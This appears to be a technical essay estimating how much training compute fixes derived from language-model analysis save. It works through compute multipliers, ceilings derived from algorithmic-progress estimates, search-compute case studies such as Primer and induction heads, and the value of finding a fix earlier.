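Suppose a chatbot adds legal warnings to cooking recipes. An analyst finds the internal signal behind the warnings and sees that it is strongly active on one of the 64 datasets used in post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. The company removes that dataset and repeats post-training, which takes 10²² FLOP. Without the analyst, engineers could have searched for the dataset by removing half of the candidates, retraining, checking for warnings, and halving again until one was left. That would take six extra runs, or 6 × 10²² FLOP. Testing one dataset at a time would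 take about 32 runs on average, or 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

Even the larger figure is only about 3 percent of a 10²⁵ FLOP pretraining run. The true saving may be smaller, because engineers could have used short trial runs or searched the datasets for legal warnings, and such a search takes almost no compute. The analysis saves the most compute when the bad examples don't resemble the behaviour they cause, since a text search then finds nothing.

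If the company would never have traced the fault without the analysis, the fix avoided no training runs. The company would have released the chatbot with the warnings or added an instruction to suppress them. The benefit is then a drop in bad answers, say from 1 recipe in 50 to 1 in 5,000, which can't be converted into training compute.

### Choosing the unit

Avoided reruns are the easiest savings to convert into compute, provided there is good evidence of what the engineers would otherwise have run. Faster inference is just as easy to convert into GPU-hours if accuracy is unchanged and the workload is known. Converting a gain in low-precision training requires a scaling law. The estimate then has the usual uncertainty about the law's exponent, plus uncertainty about the chips' actual speed.

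Expressing inference savings as training compute requires an assumption about how the freed chips are used, and a failed-run estimate requires a probability of failure that usually nobody has measured. Both estimates can still be useful if the assumption is stated next to the number. For example, a reader who sees "worth 1.03 if the risk of failure was 30 percent" but thinks the risk was 5 percent can work out a value of 1.005.

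Other gains should be reported in their own units, such as the largest model a server can hold or the share of answers with a fault. The same applies to a fix without which a run could not have finished in any form the engineers were willing to try. A multiplier of 100 or 1,000 for such a fix would only reflect how many failed attempts someone chose to imagine.

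## A ceiling from the total of algorithmic progress

An estimate of total algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, limits the combined multiplier that individual fixes can claim. Each fix's multiplier can look reasonable even when their product exceeds that total. For example, if six fixes from model analysis each had a claimed multiplier of 1.2, together they would make training 1.2⁶, or about 3 times, as efficient. If all algorithmic changes over the same period made training only 2.6 times as efficient, some of the six figures are too high, or the fixes overlap.

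The limit applies to shares that multiply to the total, as Shapley values do. The effects of removing fixes one at a time can multiply to more than the total, as they did in the ablations by Gundlach and colleagues. The limit also assumes that the other changes did no harm on balance, and it doesn't cover savings in memory, inference or failed runs.

### Image recognition from 2012 to 2019

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured a total for algorithmic progress directly by retraining old and new networks. Their baseline was AlexNet, the 2012 classifier that Zeiler and Fergus later studied, which had the correct label among its five best guesses for 79.1 percent of ImageNet images. They trained newer networks until each one matched this accuracy, and counted the compute used. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 22 times fewer passes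 through the data and half the compute per pass, so it used 44 times less compute in total. At that rate, efficiency doubled every 16 months.

Even this direct method depends on some arbitrary choices. AlexNet came within 0.3 points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if training had stopped there, the gain would have been a factor of 30. Smoothing the learning-rate schedule often raised the measured efficiency of the newer networks by a factor of 2 to 4. The target accuracy also matters. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) estimated that the compute needed to get 60 percent of images right on the first guess halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88 percent halved every 0.67 months.

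Hernandez and Brown attribute the factor of 44 to sparsity, batch normalization, residual connections, automated architecture search and better scaling of the networks. Their list doesn't include Zeiler and Fergus's finer filters. The filters may have contributed, since later designers could have inherited the idea, but they can't account for a large part of the total unless the list is badly incomplete.

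### Language models from 2012 to 2023

For language models, the best-known total comes from statistics on published models. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected the size, training data and perplexity of 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a scaling law in which parameters and data both become more effective every year:

L = A/(N · e^(g·t))^p + B/(D · e^(h·t))^q

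Here t is years since a reference date, and g and h are the growth rates of the effectiveness of parameters and data. Training compute is proportional to N times D, so the compute needed for a given loss falls at the rate g + h. That compute requirement halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000-fold, the figure Gundlach and colleagues quote for 2012 to 2023. Ho and colleagues call this a naive extrapolation and say they observed no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data. The total is also very uncertain because errors in the halving time compound over nine years. It ranges from about 190-fold with a halving time of 14.3 months to about 17 million-fold with one of 4.5 months. Ho and colleagues' method also can't separate better algorithms from better training data.

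Whitfill (2025) raises another problem in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. The formula treats all developers in a given year as having equally good algorithms, but some have better ones and may take this into account when they decide how much data to use. If they use less data, the fit underestimates how much data helps and attributes too much of the improvement to the passage of time. If they use more, the errors are reversed.

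Whitfill finds some evidence for an overestimate. Experiments that keep the algorithm fixed give a data exponent of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04. The rate of progress is inversely proportional to this exponent, so as a first pass, the rate could be about nine times too high. Because gains compound, dividing the rate by nine also divides the logarithm of the total gain by nine. This would reduce the total from 22,000 to about 3, far below the 2,400 that would remain if the total itself were divided by nine.

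A total of 3 is hard to believe, because Gundlach and colleagues found gains of 5.9 to 7.9 over an LSTM even in very small models, where they expect the difference to be smallest. Whitfill also warns that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. The bias is a good reason to distrust the estimate of 22,000, but it doesn't give a better one.

### Estimates of the current rate

Recent estimates of algorithmic progress mostly range from a factor of about 2 to 20 a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a factor of 2 to 6, based on a 2024 study. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 a year.

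Estimates based on benchmarks tend to be higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, and used it to estimate how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. Anson Ho's 2026 article for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, lists three results from that work: a factor of 6 a year from the main method, 10 from comparing models directly, and 20 from another regression. Ho's own best guess, which includes post-training, is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50.

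Part of the difference is that benchmark scores include some gains from later training, which a comparison of losses misses. Developers may also tune their models to the benchmarks. Another cause is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute. Researchers usually leave out the compute used to train the larger model, so distillation looks like a huge gain in efficiency.

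Small samples also make estimates of algorithmic progress unreliable. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from these two models would give an efficiency gain of 5¹², or about 244 million, times per year.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) looks at the price of running open-weight models at a fixed score on GPQA Diamond. After adjusting for hardware, it attributes a 3.2-fold annual fall in that price to algorithms, with a 90 percent interval of 1.5 to 6.8. This measure can include savings from quantization, which training compute doesn't reflect. The total used as a ceiling should count the same kind of saving as the fixes it is meant to limit.

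### What the total consists of

Gundlach and colleagues tried to reconstruct total algorithmic progress in language models from its parts, using their own experiments, a calculation and other people's estimates. For a training run with a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, they found a 3,360-fold gain over an LSTM. The table shows each part's share of the logarithm of that gain.

| Change | Multiplier | Share of the log gain |
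|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Scale-invariant changes | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | 3,360 | 100% |

The transformer's advantage is so large because it grows with compute. The reducible loss falls as C^(−0.093) for the modern transformer but only as C^(−0.067) for the LSTM. To match a transformer trained with compute C, the LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), so the ratio of LSTM compute to transformer compute grows as C^0.39. Every tenfold increase in C raises this ratio by a factor of about 2.4. In the experiments, the modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a high loss and 29 times as efficient at a lower one.

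The rebalancing concerns how developers divide compute between model size and data. Under an influential rule from 2020, developers would use most of any extra compute for larger models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and data should grow equally. Gundlach and colleagues used Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law to calculate how much compute efficiency is lost by following the older rule, but they note that it is unclear which rule many developers followed.

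The 2.6 appears to be the product of two figures. The first, taken from other studies, is a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The second is the 1.33 that Gundlach and colleagues measured for four component changes together. They left out tokenizers and data selection because the available estimates were too uncertain.

The total of 3,360 is very sensitive to the gap between the two exponents. Changing the gap by 25 percent in either direction gives totals from 485 to 35,860, if the curves still pass through the loss measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP. If the coefficient in the formula stays fixed instead, the range is 17 to 2.16 million, but those curves no longer fit the measured losses, so the narrower range is more informative. Epoch AI also criticizes the extrapolation, which covers about five orders of magnitude for the LSTM, because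 scale dependence might change with scale. None of this affects the 2.6, because it doesn't depend on how LSTMs scale.

### Growth that depends on the reference algorithm

When gains depend on scale, the rate of progress depends on the reference algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers that differ only in compute, which increases each year. Their multiplier grows by about 63 percent a year compared with LSTMs, but stays at 2 compared with dense transformers, which use all their parameters for every token. Both results are correct, even though the algorithm doesn't change during the series.

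Some of the progress that Ho and colleagues attribute to time may therefore come from larger budgets that made better use of the transformer. An analyst who improved a transformer in 2022 did not cause the growth in budgets, which is another reason to measure her fix against the recipe that engineers were already using.

The ceiling also depends on how much compute the user has. For runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all algorithmic progress together could have cut the compute needed by a factor of only about 20. A university group that trains small models has had far less to gain than a frontier company from new algorithms, including any that came from analysis.

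### The ceiling in logarithms

Because the gains multiply, one has to divide them on a logarithmic scale. If the total is M and analysis-derived fixes deserve a share s of its logarithm, their combined multiplier is

m = M^s

Ho and colleagues use this scale to measure the transformer's contribution. They estimate its compute-equivalent gain at 7.2, and the logarithm of 7.2 is about 20 percent of the logarithm of 22,000. Dividing 7.2 by 22,000 would instead put the contribution at 0.03 percent.

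If all analysis-derived fixes are among the scale-invariant changes, their combined multiplier is at most 2.6, the multiplier for all of those changes together. If analysis accounts for a tenth of the log gain, its multiplier is 2.6^0.1, or about 1.10. The tenth is illustrative, and no study has measured the true share. The table shows how the result changes with the share and the total.

| Assumed share | Of 2.6 | Of 3,360 | Of 22,000 |
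|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.11 |
| 10% | 1.10 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 58 | 148 |
| 100% | 2.6 | 3,360 | 22,000 |

A fix that cuts the reducible loss by 1 percent has a multiplier of 1.07 to 1.11 under the exponents used earlier, so one such fix would take up most or all of the 1.10.

The formula can also be solved for the share, s = ln m / ln M. If one analysis-derived fix among these changes is claimed to have a multiplier of 1.2, it must account for at least 19 percent of the changes' combined log gain. If analysis contributed nothing to mixture-of-experts models, the available total is only 1.33, and the same fix would account for 64 percent of the log gain. The claim could still be true, but it needs strong evidence.

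If we used the 2.7 from individual training curves instead of the 1.33, the total for scale-invariant changes would be 5.4. A tenth of that total on a log scale would be a factor of 1.18.

### Gains that could raise the ceiling

The figure of 1.10 assumes that analysis had no part in the two scale-dependent changes. This is reasonable for the rebalancing, which came from fitting curves to the losses of many training runs, without looking inside the models. For the transformer, crediting analysis with even a tenth of the log gain from the factor of 352 would give a multiplier of 1.8, far more than the same share of the smaller changes would give.

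Some gains that look constant may also grow with compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies of mixture-of-experts models, one that estimates a gain of 7 at 10²² FLOP and one that estimates a gain of 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP. The studies disagree about the size of the gain, but both find that it rises with compute. The gain from a fix found through model analysis could also rise with compute, so the fix's value and the total of algorithmic progress have to refer to the same amount of compute.

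Small innovations missing from the reconstruction could also raise the total. The reconstruction's 3,360 is about 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000 from Ho and colleagues. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that data selection, tokenizers, errors in the exponents or a long tail of other innovations could explain the gap. If small component changes made up the whole gap, their total would be a factor of 17 instead of 2.6, and a tenth of that on a log scale would be a factor of 1.33.

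Companies also keep many of their methods secret. Cunningham and colleagues list the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside AI companies among the biggest unknowns in their field. Suppose that secret component changes gave a further factor of 2. If analysis accounted for a tenth of that log gain, as before, its multiplier would rise only from 1.10 to 1.18. If it accounted for half, the multiplier would be 1.10 × √2, or 1.56. An outsider can't rule this out, because a company that uses analysis successfully has little reason to publish the result.

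The totals also end in 2023, before several of the fixes described earlier came into use, such as QK-Clip (2025). *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), an essay by Beren Millidge, cites signs that algorithms have begun to contribute more than they did between 2022 and 2024, including new forms of attention, the Muon optimizer and the breakthroughs that made reinforcement learning work. If efficiency has grown tenfold a year since 2023, as Epoch AI's best guess implies, it has grown by a factor of 1,000 in three years. On a log scale, a tenth of that gain is a factor of 2.0 and a hundredth is a factor of 1.07. Much of the gain probably came from better data and later stages of training, so a tenth may be too generous for fixes to the architecture.

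### How much of the progress is data

*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* argues that most algorithmic progress comes from better data. If that is right, the total gain from architecture changes is smaller than the overall rate of progress suggests. Epoch AI considers the argument plausible because developers have moved from raw web text to heavily filtered and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks that models should do well. But some studies that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still find very fast progress.

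Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the claim by experiment. They chose a public model recipe and a public text collection to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models with different combinations of recipe and text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The text collections ranged from OpenWebText, which contains web pages upvoted by Reddit users, to the carefully filtered UltraFineWeb. Losses on different texts aren't comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data gave a compute multiplier of 12.0 and the newer recipes gave 3.7.

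Patel and Han conclude that the two gains are mostly independent, because the sum of a model effect and a data effect explains 88 percent of the variation in benchmark scores. The compute multipliers for the two gains overlap more than this suggests. The product of 12.0 and 3.7 is 44, but the joint gain was 1.57 times a year, or about 15 over six years. Splitting the logarithm of 15 in proportion to the logarithms of 12.0 and 3.7 gives a multiplier of about 2.5 for the model recipes. This is close to the 2.6 above, partly by coincidence, since the two figures cover different changes and years. A tenth of the model recipes' log gain is again a multiplier of about 1.10.

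The split could look different in large models. Patel and Han expect careful filtering to matter less there, because large models have room for lower-quality text and need so much text overall that strict filtering would force them to repeat the same pages. Better architectures may matter more at that scale, mainly by keeping training stable and making more compute usable. The factor of 12 is also high compared with other evidence. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP in which most older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another.

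Analysis can also lead to better data, for instance by tracing a fault to a bad dataset. The value of such a fix has a higher ceiling because it falls under the larger total for data. But Patel and Han report researcher Ryan Greenblatt's remark that many past improvements in data look like ones automated researchers could find simply by training on different datasets and comparing the results. The easier that search is, the sooner someone would have found the same improvement without the analysis.

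## Compute saved in finding the fix

A compute multiplier measures how much compute a fix saves each time engineers use it. Analysis can also save search compute, the compute engineers spend on experiments to find a fix. They save it only once, and only if they would otherwise have run those experiments.

Orgad and colleagues claim that interpretability can narrow the search for a fix. Checking this for a particular fix requires estimating how much compute the avoided trials would have used, then subtracting the compute used by the analysis.

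### Trials avoided and analyses that failed

Let n₀ be the number of trials engineers would have run without the analysis, n₁ the number they still run with it, and c the compute per trial. If the analyses take compute A in total, the net saving in search compute is

S = (n₀ − n₁) · c − A

A has to include the analyses that led nowhere, because a team can't know beforehand which ones will lead to a fix. Failed analyses also add trials, since a plausible but wrong diagnosis usually leads someone to test a change that doesn't help.

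Suppose a sweep would take 200 trials of 10¹⁹ FLOP each, and a correct diagnosis cuts this to 20, avoiding 180 trials, or 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP. Suppose also that each analysis takes 10²⁰ FLOP and that each failed analysis leads to five useless trials. The table gives the result in units of 10²⁰ FLOP.

| Analyses per useful fix | Trials avoided | Cost of analyses | Trials wasted on wrong diagnoses | Net saving |
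|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 1 | 0 | 17 |
| 10 | 18 | 10 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 18 | 20 | 9.5 | −11.5 |

The team breaks even at about 12 analyses per fix. If it needs 20, the sweep would have used less compute. But a paper about the one successful analysis would report a saving of 17 in every row.

Searches also fail. If only one sweep in three finds a fix, engineers without analysis need an average of 600 trials per fix, and a correct diagnosis avoids 580 of them. Omitting either method's failures makes the other method look worse than it is.

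Many analyses need very little compute. Running a model on text without training it takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so passing 10 million tokens through a model with 1 billion parameters takes 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Training that model on 20 billion tokens takes 6,000 times as much. Such an analysis mostly takes researchers' time, which S does not include. An analysis that requires training new models can need much more compute.

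### A change that researchers reached by several routes

One small change to the transformer lets us compare ways of finding a fix, because one group found it by automated search and others found close variants by other means. The change mixes each token's vector with those of the few tokens just before it. An ordinary transformer has to use attention for this, even when a token only needs information from its immediate neighbour.

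So, Mańke and colleagues (2021), in *Primer*, described the automated search. They wrote the transformer as a program made of basic mathematical operations, then let an evolutionary algorithm delete, insert and alter instructions at random. The algorithm trained each new program briefly and kept those with the lowest perplexity. After about 25,000 candidates, most of the gain came from two changes. One squares the output of the activation function. The other is a short convolution on the queries, keys and values of each attention head. For a key it is

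k′_t = w₀ ⊙ k_t + w₁ ⊙ k_(t−1) + w₂ ⊙ k_(t−2)

where the w are learned vectors of weights and ⊙ multiplies element by element. Others had already put convolutions into transformers, though So and colleagues knew of nobody who had put them in this position.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, arrived at a similar change by studying attention heads. An induction head continues text that has appeared before. If a text mentions "Marie Curie" and "Marie" comes up again, the head attends to the token that followed "Marie" last time and makes "Curie" more likely to come next. For the head to find "Curie" this way, the key for "Curie" must hold information about the token before it. An ordinary key comes only from the token's own vector, so a head in an earlier layer has to copy "Marie" into that vector first. Induction heads therefore need at least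 two layers.

To test this explanation, Olsson and colleagues gave some models "smeared" keys:

k′_t = s · k_t + (1 − s) · k_(t−1)

Each head learns its own weight s, between 0 and 1. If the explanation was right, a single layer should now be enough. The researchers measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. One-layer models normally gain little of this ability, but with smeared keys they gained much more, and two-layer models gained it earlier in training. The smeared key is a narrower version of So and colleagues' convolution. It applies only to keys, looks back one token instead of two, and uses one weight per head.

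In December 2022, *Hungry Hungry Hippos* introduced H3, a layer for state space models, which carry a running summary of the text instead of attending to every earlier token. H3 was designed to help these models recall earlier tokens and compare them with later ones, and it includes a short-range mixing step. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2*, Allen-Zhu (2026) says the short convolutions in several later alternatives to attention, including Mamba and Gated DeltaNet, were modeled on H3.

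*Physics of Language Models: Part 4.1* (2025) introduced the latest related method, Canon layers. A Canon layer adds to each vector a weighted sum of itself and the three vectors before it, at up to four places in every transformer layer. The idea came from a "synthetic playground", in which small models train on artificial tasks that each test one ability, such as combining several facts. These tasks mainly test what a model can do, not how it does it, so Canon layers are not clearly a fix derived from model analysis. H3 is at best a partial one. Smeared keys are the only version that came directly from an explanation of how a model works internally, and they appeared after Primer.

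### What the automated search cost

So and colleagues estimated that their search used about 2.14 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 8.6 × 10¹⁶ per candidate. They then trained an ordinary transformer with 1.9 billion parameters, which took 2.96 × 10²² FLOP, and found that Primer could match it with a third of the compute. Primer therefore saved 1.98 × 10²² FLOP in that one comparison, about nine times the compute used in the search.

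The factor of three may be too high for a modern recipe. In another test, Primer was 4.2 times as efficient as an older transformer but only twice as efficient as one with better normalization and activation functions. Even if the factor were 1.4, Primer would have saved 8.5 × 10²¹ FLOP in the large comparison, four times the compute used in the search.

In their search, So and colleagues stopped weak candidates early and used at most seven hours of training as a stand-in for a full day, which together cut the compute by a factor of 21. Without these shortcuts, the search would have taken about 4.6 × 10²² FLOP, more than twice what Primer saved in that comparison. An estimate of n₀ · c therefore depends on how well the engineers would have searched.

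The compute saved also depends on what the engineers already suspected. The search had to cover an enormous range of programs, and 78 percent of random programs as long as the transformer could not train for more than five minutes. But its list of operations included ready-made convolutions of four widths. An engineer who suspected that short convolutions might help could have tried those four widths at four places in the layer. Training each of the 16 versions for the full day would have taken about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a seventieth of the compute used in the whole search.

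If an analyst had explained induction heads before 2021, she might therefore have saved one team 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and another team 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, before subtracting the compute used in her analysis. The larger figure also overstates the saving from the convolution alone, because the same search found the squared activation function, which So and colleagues consider the more effective change.

### What was left for analysis to save

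After So and colleagues published Primer, n₀ was close to zero for anyone who read it. The later account of induction heads could have saved trials in finding the convolution only for people who had never heard of Primer or didn't trust a change that nobody could explain.

If the analysis had come first, the compute saved would depend on how much the analysis itself used, which is hard to pin down. Olsson and colleagues studied models of many sizes, up to 13 billion parameters. Their step counts imply that the largest saw at least 1.4 × 10¹¹ tokens, which would take about 10²² FLOP, five times as much as the Primer search. But if their company, Anthropic, would have trained that model anyway, only the extra work of analysing it counts. In a model with just two layers, one of the researchers, Chris Olah, first noticed the sudden change during training that led them to induction heads. The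 analysis therefore used either almost no compute or more than the search it might have replaced, depending on which models one counts.

Finding where else the mixing would help could save more compute. Primer applies it only to queries, keys and values, while Canon layers also apply it to the inputs of the attention and feed-forward steps and inside the feed-forward step. Allen-Zhu tested Canon layers in transformers with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. These models reached the ordinary transformer's final score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with about 28 percent fewer tokens. The layers made each training step 2 to 3 percent slower, so the saving in time is about 26 percent, or a factor of 1.35. This figure is for one benchmark, and the recipe with Canon layers also changed the rotary encoding.

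At academic scale, with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens (about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP per run), random variation between runs hid most of this gain. It became clear in runs with ten times as many tokens and a better dataset. Engineers who judged each version by standard benchmarks might therefore have needed trials of about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP to tell whether it helped, and avoiding even ten of these would save 8 × 10²² FLOP.

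But small-scale tests can save the same compute without any analysis of a model's internals. Allen-Zhu reports that runs in the synthetic playground used 100 to 1,000 times less compute and had already shown the benefit of Canon layers. Analysis saves compute mostly by reducing the number of trials, so it saves less when each trial uses little compute. Primer's trials used even less compute than the playground runs, and they did identify the convolution, perhaps because they compared perplexity, which tends to be less noisy than benchmark scores.

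An explanation can also reduce the number of trials by showing which ones aren't worth running. Gated DeltaNet has a more elaborate memory than the older gated linear attention, and in Allen-Zhu's comparisons it scored up to 1.1 points higher on a set of standard benchmarks. When both had Canon layers, their scores were within 0.3 points of each other. Allen-Zhu infers that much of the more elaborate mechanism may just be mixing neighbouring tokens. If researchers had known this earlier, some might have skipped experiments with similar designs, but the compute saved would be hard to estimate because there is no record of experiments that weren't run.

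### What known innovations cost to develop

Few papers report the compute used in their search as openly as *Primer*. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) tries to supply some of the missing figures. It lists 36 innovations used in pretraining Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models of their time, and adds up the compute for the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. Nine needed almost no compute, generally because they perform the same calculation more efficiently. The table shows some of the others.

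| Innovation | Year | Compute for published experiments (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| RMSNorm | 2019 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| SwiGLU | 2020 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ |
| Rotary encoding | 2021 | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| LLM.int8() | 2022 | 1.4 × 10²¹ |
| Multi-head latent attention | 2024 | 1.6 × 10²³ |
| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ |

(Multi-head latent attention compresses the keys and values that a model stores, and multi-token prediction trains a model to predict several tokens ahead.)

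LLM.int8(), the outlier fix by Dettmers and colleagues, came from analysis, and its published experiments took about two-thirds as much compute as the entire Primer search. Barnett's figure for those experiments combines the study of outliers with the tests of the finished method, so it doesn't show that the analysis itself took much compute. For Primer, the tests by So and colleagues took far more compute than their search did. Engineers have to test a promising change at scale however they found it, so the compute for these tests belongs in both n₀ and n₁ and cancels out.

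Barnett warns that the estimates leave out unpublished failed experiments, so they are lower bounds on the compute researchers used. The compute an innovation required could be lower than the estimates, since researchers with less compute might have managed with smaller experiments. The compute saved in finding a fix depends on how much researchers would actually have used, even if part of it was wasted.

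Suppose that finding each innovation by trial would have taken ten times its published compute. For rotary encoding, the search would have taken about 10²¹ FLOP, a ten-thousandth of a 10²⁵ FLOP training run. Even a fix with a multiplier of 1.01 would save a hundred times that much in the run. For multi-head latent attention, the search would have taken 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 16 percent of the run. Avoiding a search that large could save more compute than a small fix saves in its first large run.

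Barnett also finds that, among innovations that needed significant compute to develop, the amount used grew by a factor of 2.5 a year (95 percent confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). If trials keep needing more compute, avoiding each one will save more. Barnett suggests linking the compute used to develop each innovation to its compute-equivalent gain, which would show how much compute different kinds of research return for each FLOP used. Separating innovations found through analysis from those found through search would make that comparison directly useful for valuing fixes from analysis.

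### Measuring the saving by experiment

Historical cases can't show how many trials people would have run without an analysis, but an experiment could. A researcher could give many teams the same flawed training recipe, a compute budget and a target loss. Half the teams would get tools for looking at attention patterns and activations, and the rest would see only loss curves and test scores. The researcher would record the total compute each team used to reach the target, including failed trials and the analysis. The ratio between the two groups' typical totals would measure the compute saved in finding a fix for that kind of fault.

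Luck would affect the results a lot. If the compute used by teams in the same group typically varied by a factor of about three, the researcher would need about 44 teams per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a halving in compute. Few people could pay for 88 teams of engineers, but AI agents might be able to take their place. If each agent ran 50 trials of 10¹⁹ FLOP, the trials would take 4.4 × 10²² FLOP in total, a little less than one of Allen-Zhu's 8-billion-parameter runs, which cost roughly $100,000.

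The choice of faults could still decide the outcome. Tools for reading activations will look excellent if every fault shows up clearly in activations. Taking faults from real projects would be fairer, but agents may remember the published solutions from training. Researchers can avoid this by planting faults in secret, but those faults may not resemble the ones engineers run into.

Part of the setup needed to measure this saving already exists. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a GPT-2 model in the shortest time, with each record building on earlier ones. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka et al., 2025) turns it into 19 tasks. In each task, an AI agent receives the training script of one record and tries to reproduce the improvement that led to the next. The agent gets either no hint or one of three kinds, ranging from pseudocode to a description like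 one in a research paper.

These hints reveal the improvement itself. To test the value of analysis, one could replace them with a diagnosis, such as "several heads attend only to the previous token", and see how much compute the agent saves. Since the agent would not have to produce the diagnosis itself, the test would measure (n₀ − n₁) · c without subtracting A.

The speedrun's list of records could also provide historical data. One could find the records whose contributors examined heads or activations before choosing their change, and compare them with the rest. But a record gives the training time of a successful run and omits failed attempts, so contributors would also have to report how many trials they ran and what gave them the idea. And because the competition rewards speed, some records come from better use of the hardware and have no compute multiplier.

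### When AI agents run the experiments

In mid-2025, the agents that Zhao, Magka and colleagues tested struggled to reproduce known improvements even with detailed hints. Agents have become much more capable since then, so this is weak evidence about what they can do now. If they can run and interpret experiments on their own, searching takes less human labour, and engineers may try many changes they would once have thought not worth the effort. Analysis could then avoid more trials, but engineers could also search more easily without it.

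Agents use compute too. Suppose an agent reads and writes 10 million tokens while choosing and running one trial, and the model behind it uses 100 billion parameters per token. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, that is 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. This is 2 percent of the compute for a trial of 10²⁰ FLOP, but 23 times the compute for an average trial in the Primer search, where a simple program made changes at random. When trials are that small, random search can run 24 of them with the compute an agent needs to plan and run one, so the agent's choices have to be much better than random to save compute.

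The same agents could also do the analysis. Examining activations takes little compute but a lot of labour, so handing it to agents would replace paid human work with compute. If an agent needs 100 million tokens per analysis, it uses 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP each time, and 20 analyses for one useful fix would take 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Experiments that compare agents with and without analysis tools therefore need to count the agents' compute in both groups, or the comparison will be biased towards whichever group uses more tokens to choose its trials.

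## How much earlier the fix arrived, and what that is worth

Searching for a fix takes calendar time as well as compute, and engineers keep training models without the fix until somebody finds it. An analysis that leads to the fix sooner can therefore be valuable even if the experiments it replaced would have used little compute. The counterfactual date of a fix is the date engineers would have started using it without the analysis. The time advanced, T, is the interval between the date they actually started using it and the counterfactual date. If engineers started using a fix on 1 March and would otherwise have started on 1 November, T is eight months.

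### The size of a lead and its length

People often express the size of an improvement in months too, which makes it easy to confuse with T. If ordinary algorithmic progress multiplies efficiency by e^g every year, a fix with a compute multiplier of m is worth

ln m / g

years of that progress. Multiplying by 12 gives its progress-equivalent months. If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, close to the 8.4 months that Ho and colleagues estimated, efficiency grows 2.83-fold a year and g is 1.04. A fix with a multiplier of 1.2 is then worth 0.182/1.04, or 0.175 years, which is 2.1 months.

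Models also improve because companies train them with more compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute budgets of notable models grow 4.1-fold a year. When this growth is combined with algorithmic progress, effective compute grows 11.6-fold a year, and the same fix is worth only 0.9 months. If only algorithmic progress is counted, the fix is worth about one month at Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year, and 4.5 months at 63 percent a year, the rate measured against LSTMs.

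These figures measure how far ahead developers are while they have the fix, regardless of when anyone else would have found it. T measures how long they stay ahead. If a fix with a multiplier of 1.2 comes eight months early, then for those eight months developers have models about 0.9 months sooner than they otherwise would. The lead ends on the date the fix would otherwise have been found, unless it has sped up other research in the meantime.

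This changes the answer for a researcher who, like Soares, worries about bringing dangerous systems closer. Publishing a fix two years early takes two years off the time to prepare only if the danger depends on that particular fix or if the fix is large enough to replace two years of growth. At 11.6-fold growth a year, that would take a multiplier of about 135. A fix with a multiplier of 1.2 shortens the time by less than a month, however early it is published.

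The best-known attempt to measure technological jumps in years is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which covers 38 trends in areas from bridge spans to chess programs. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* defines the size of a jump as the number of years the old trend would have needed to produce the latest gain, minus the years that actually passed. If a measure had been rising by 2 units a year and then went from 600 to 800 in five years, the gain represents 100 years of progress at the old rate, so the jump is 95 years.

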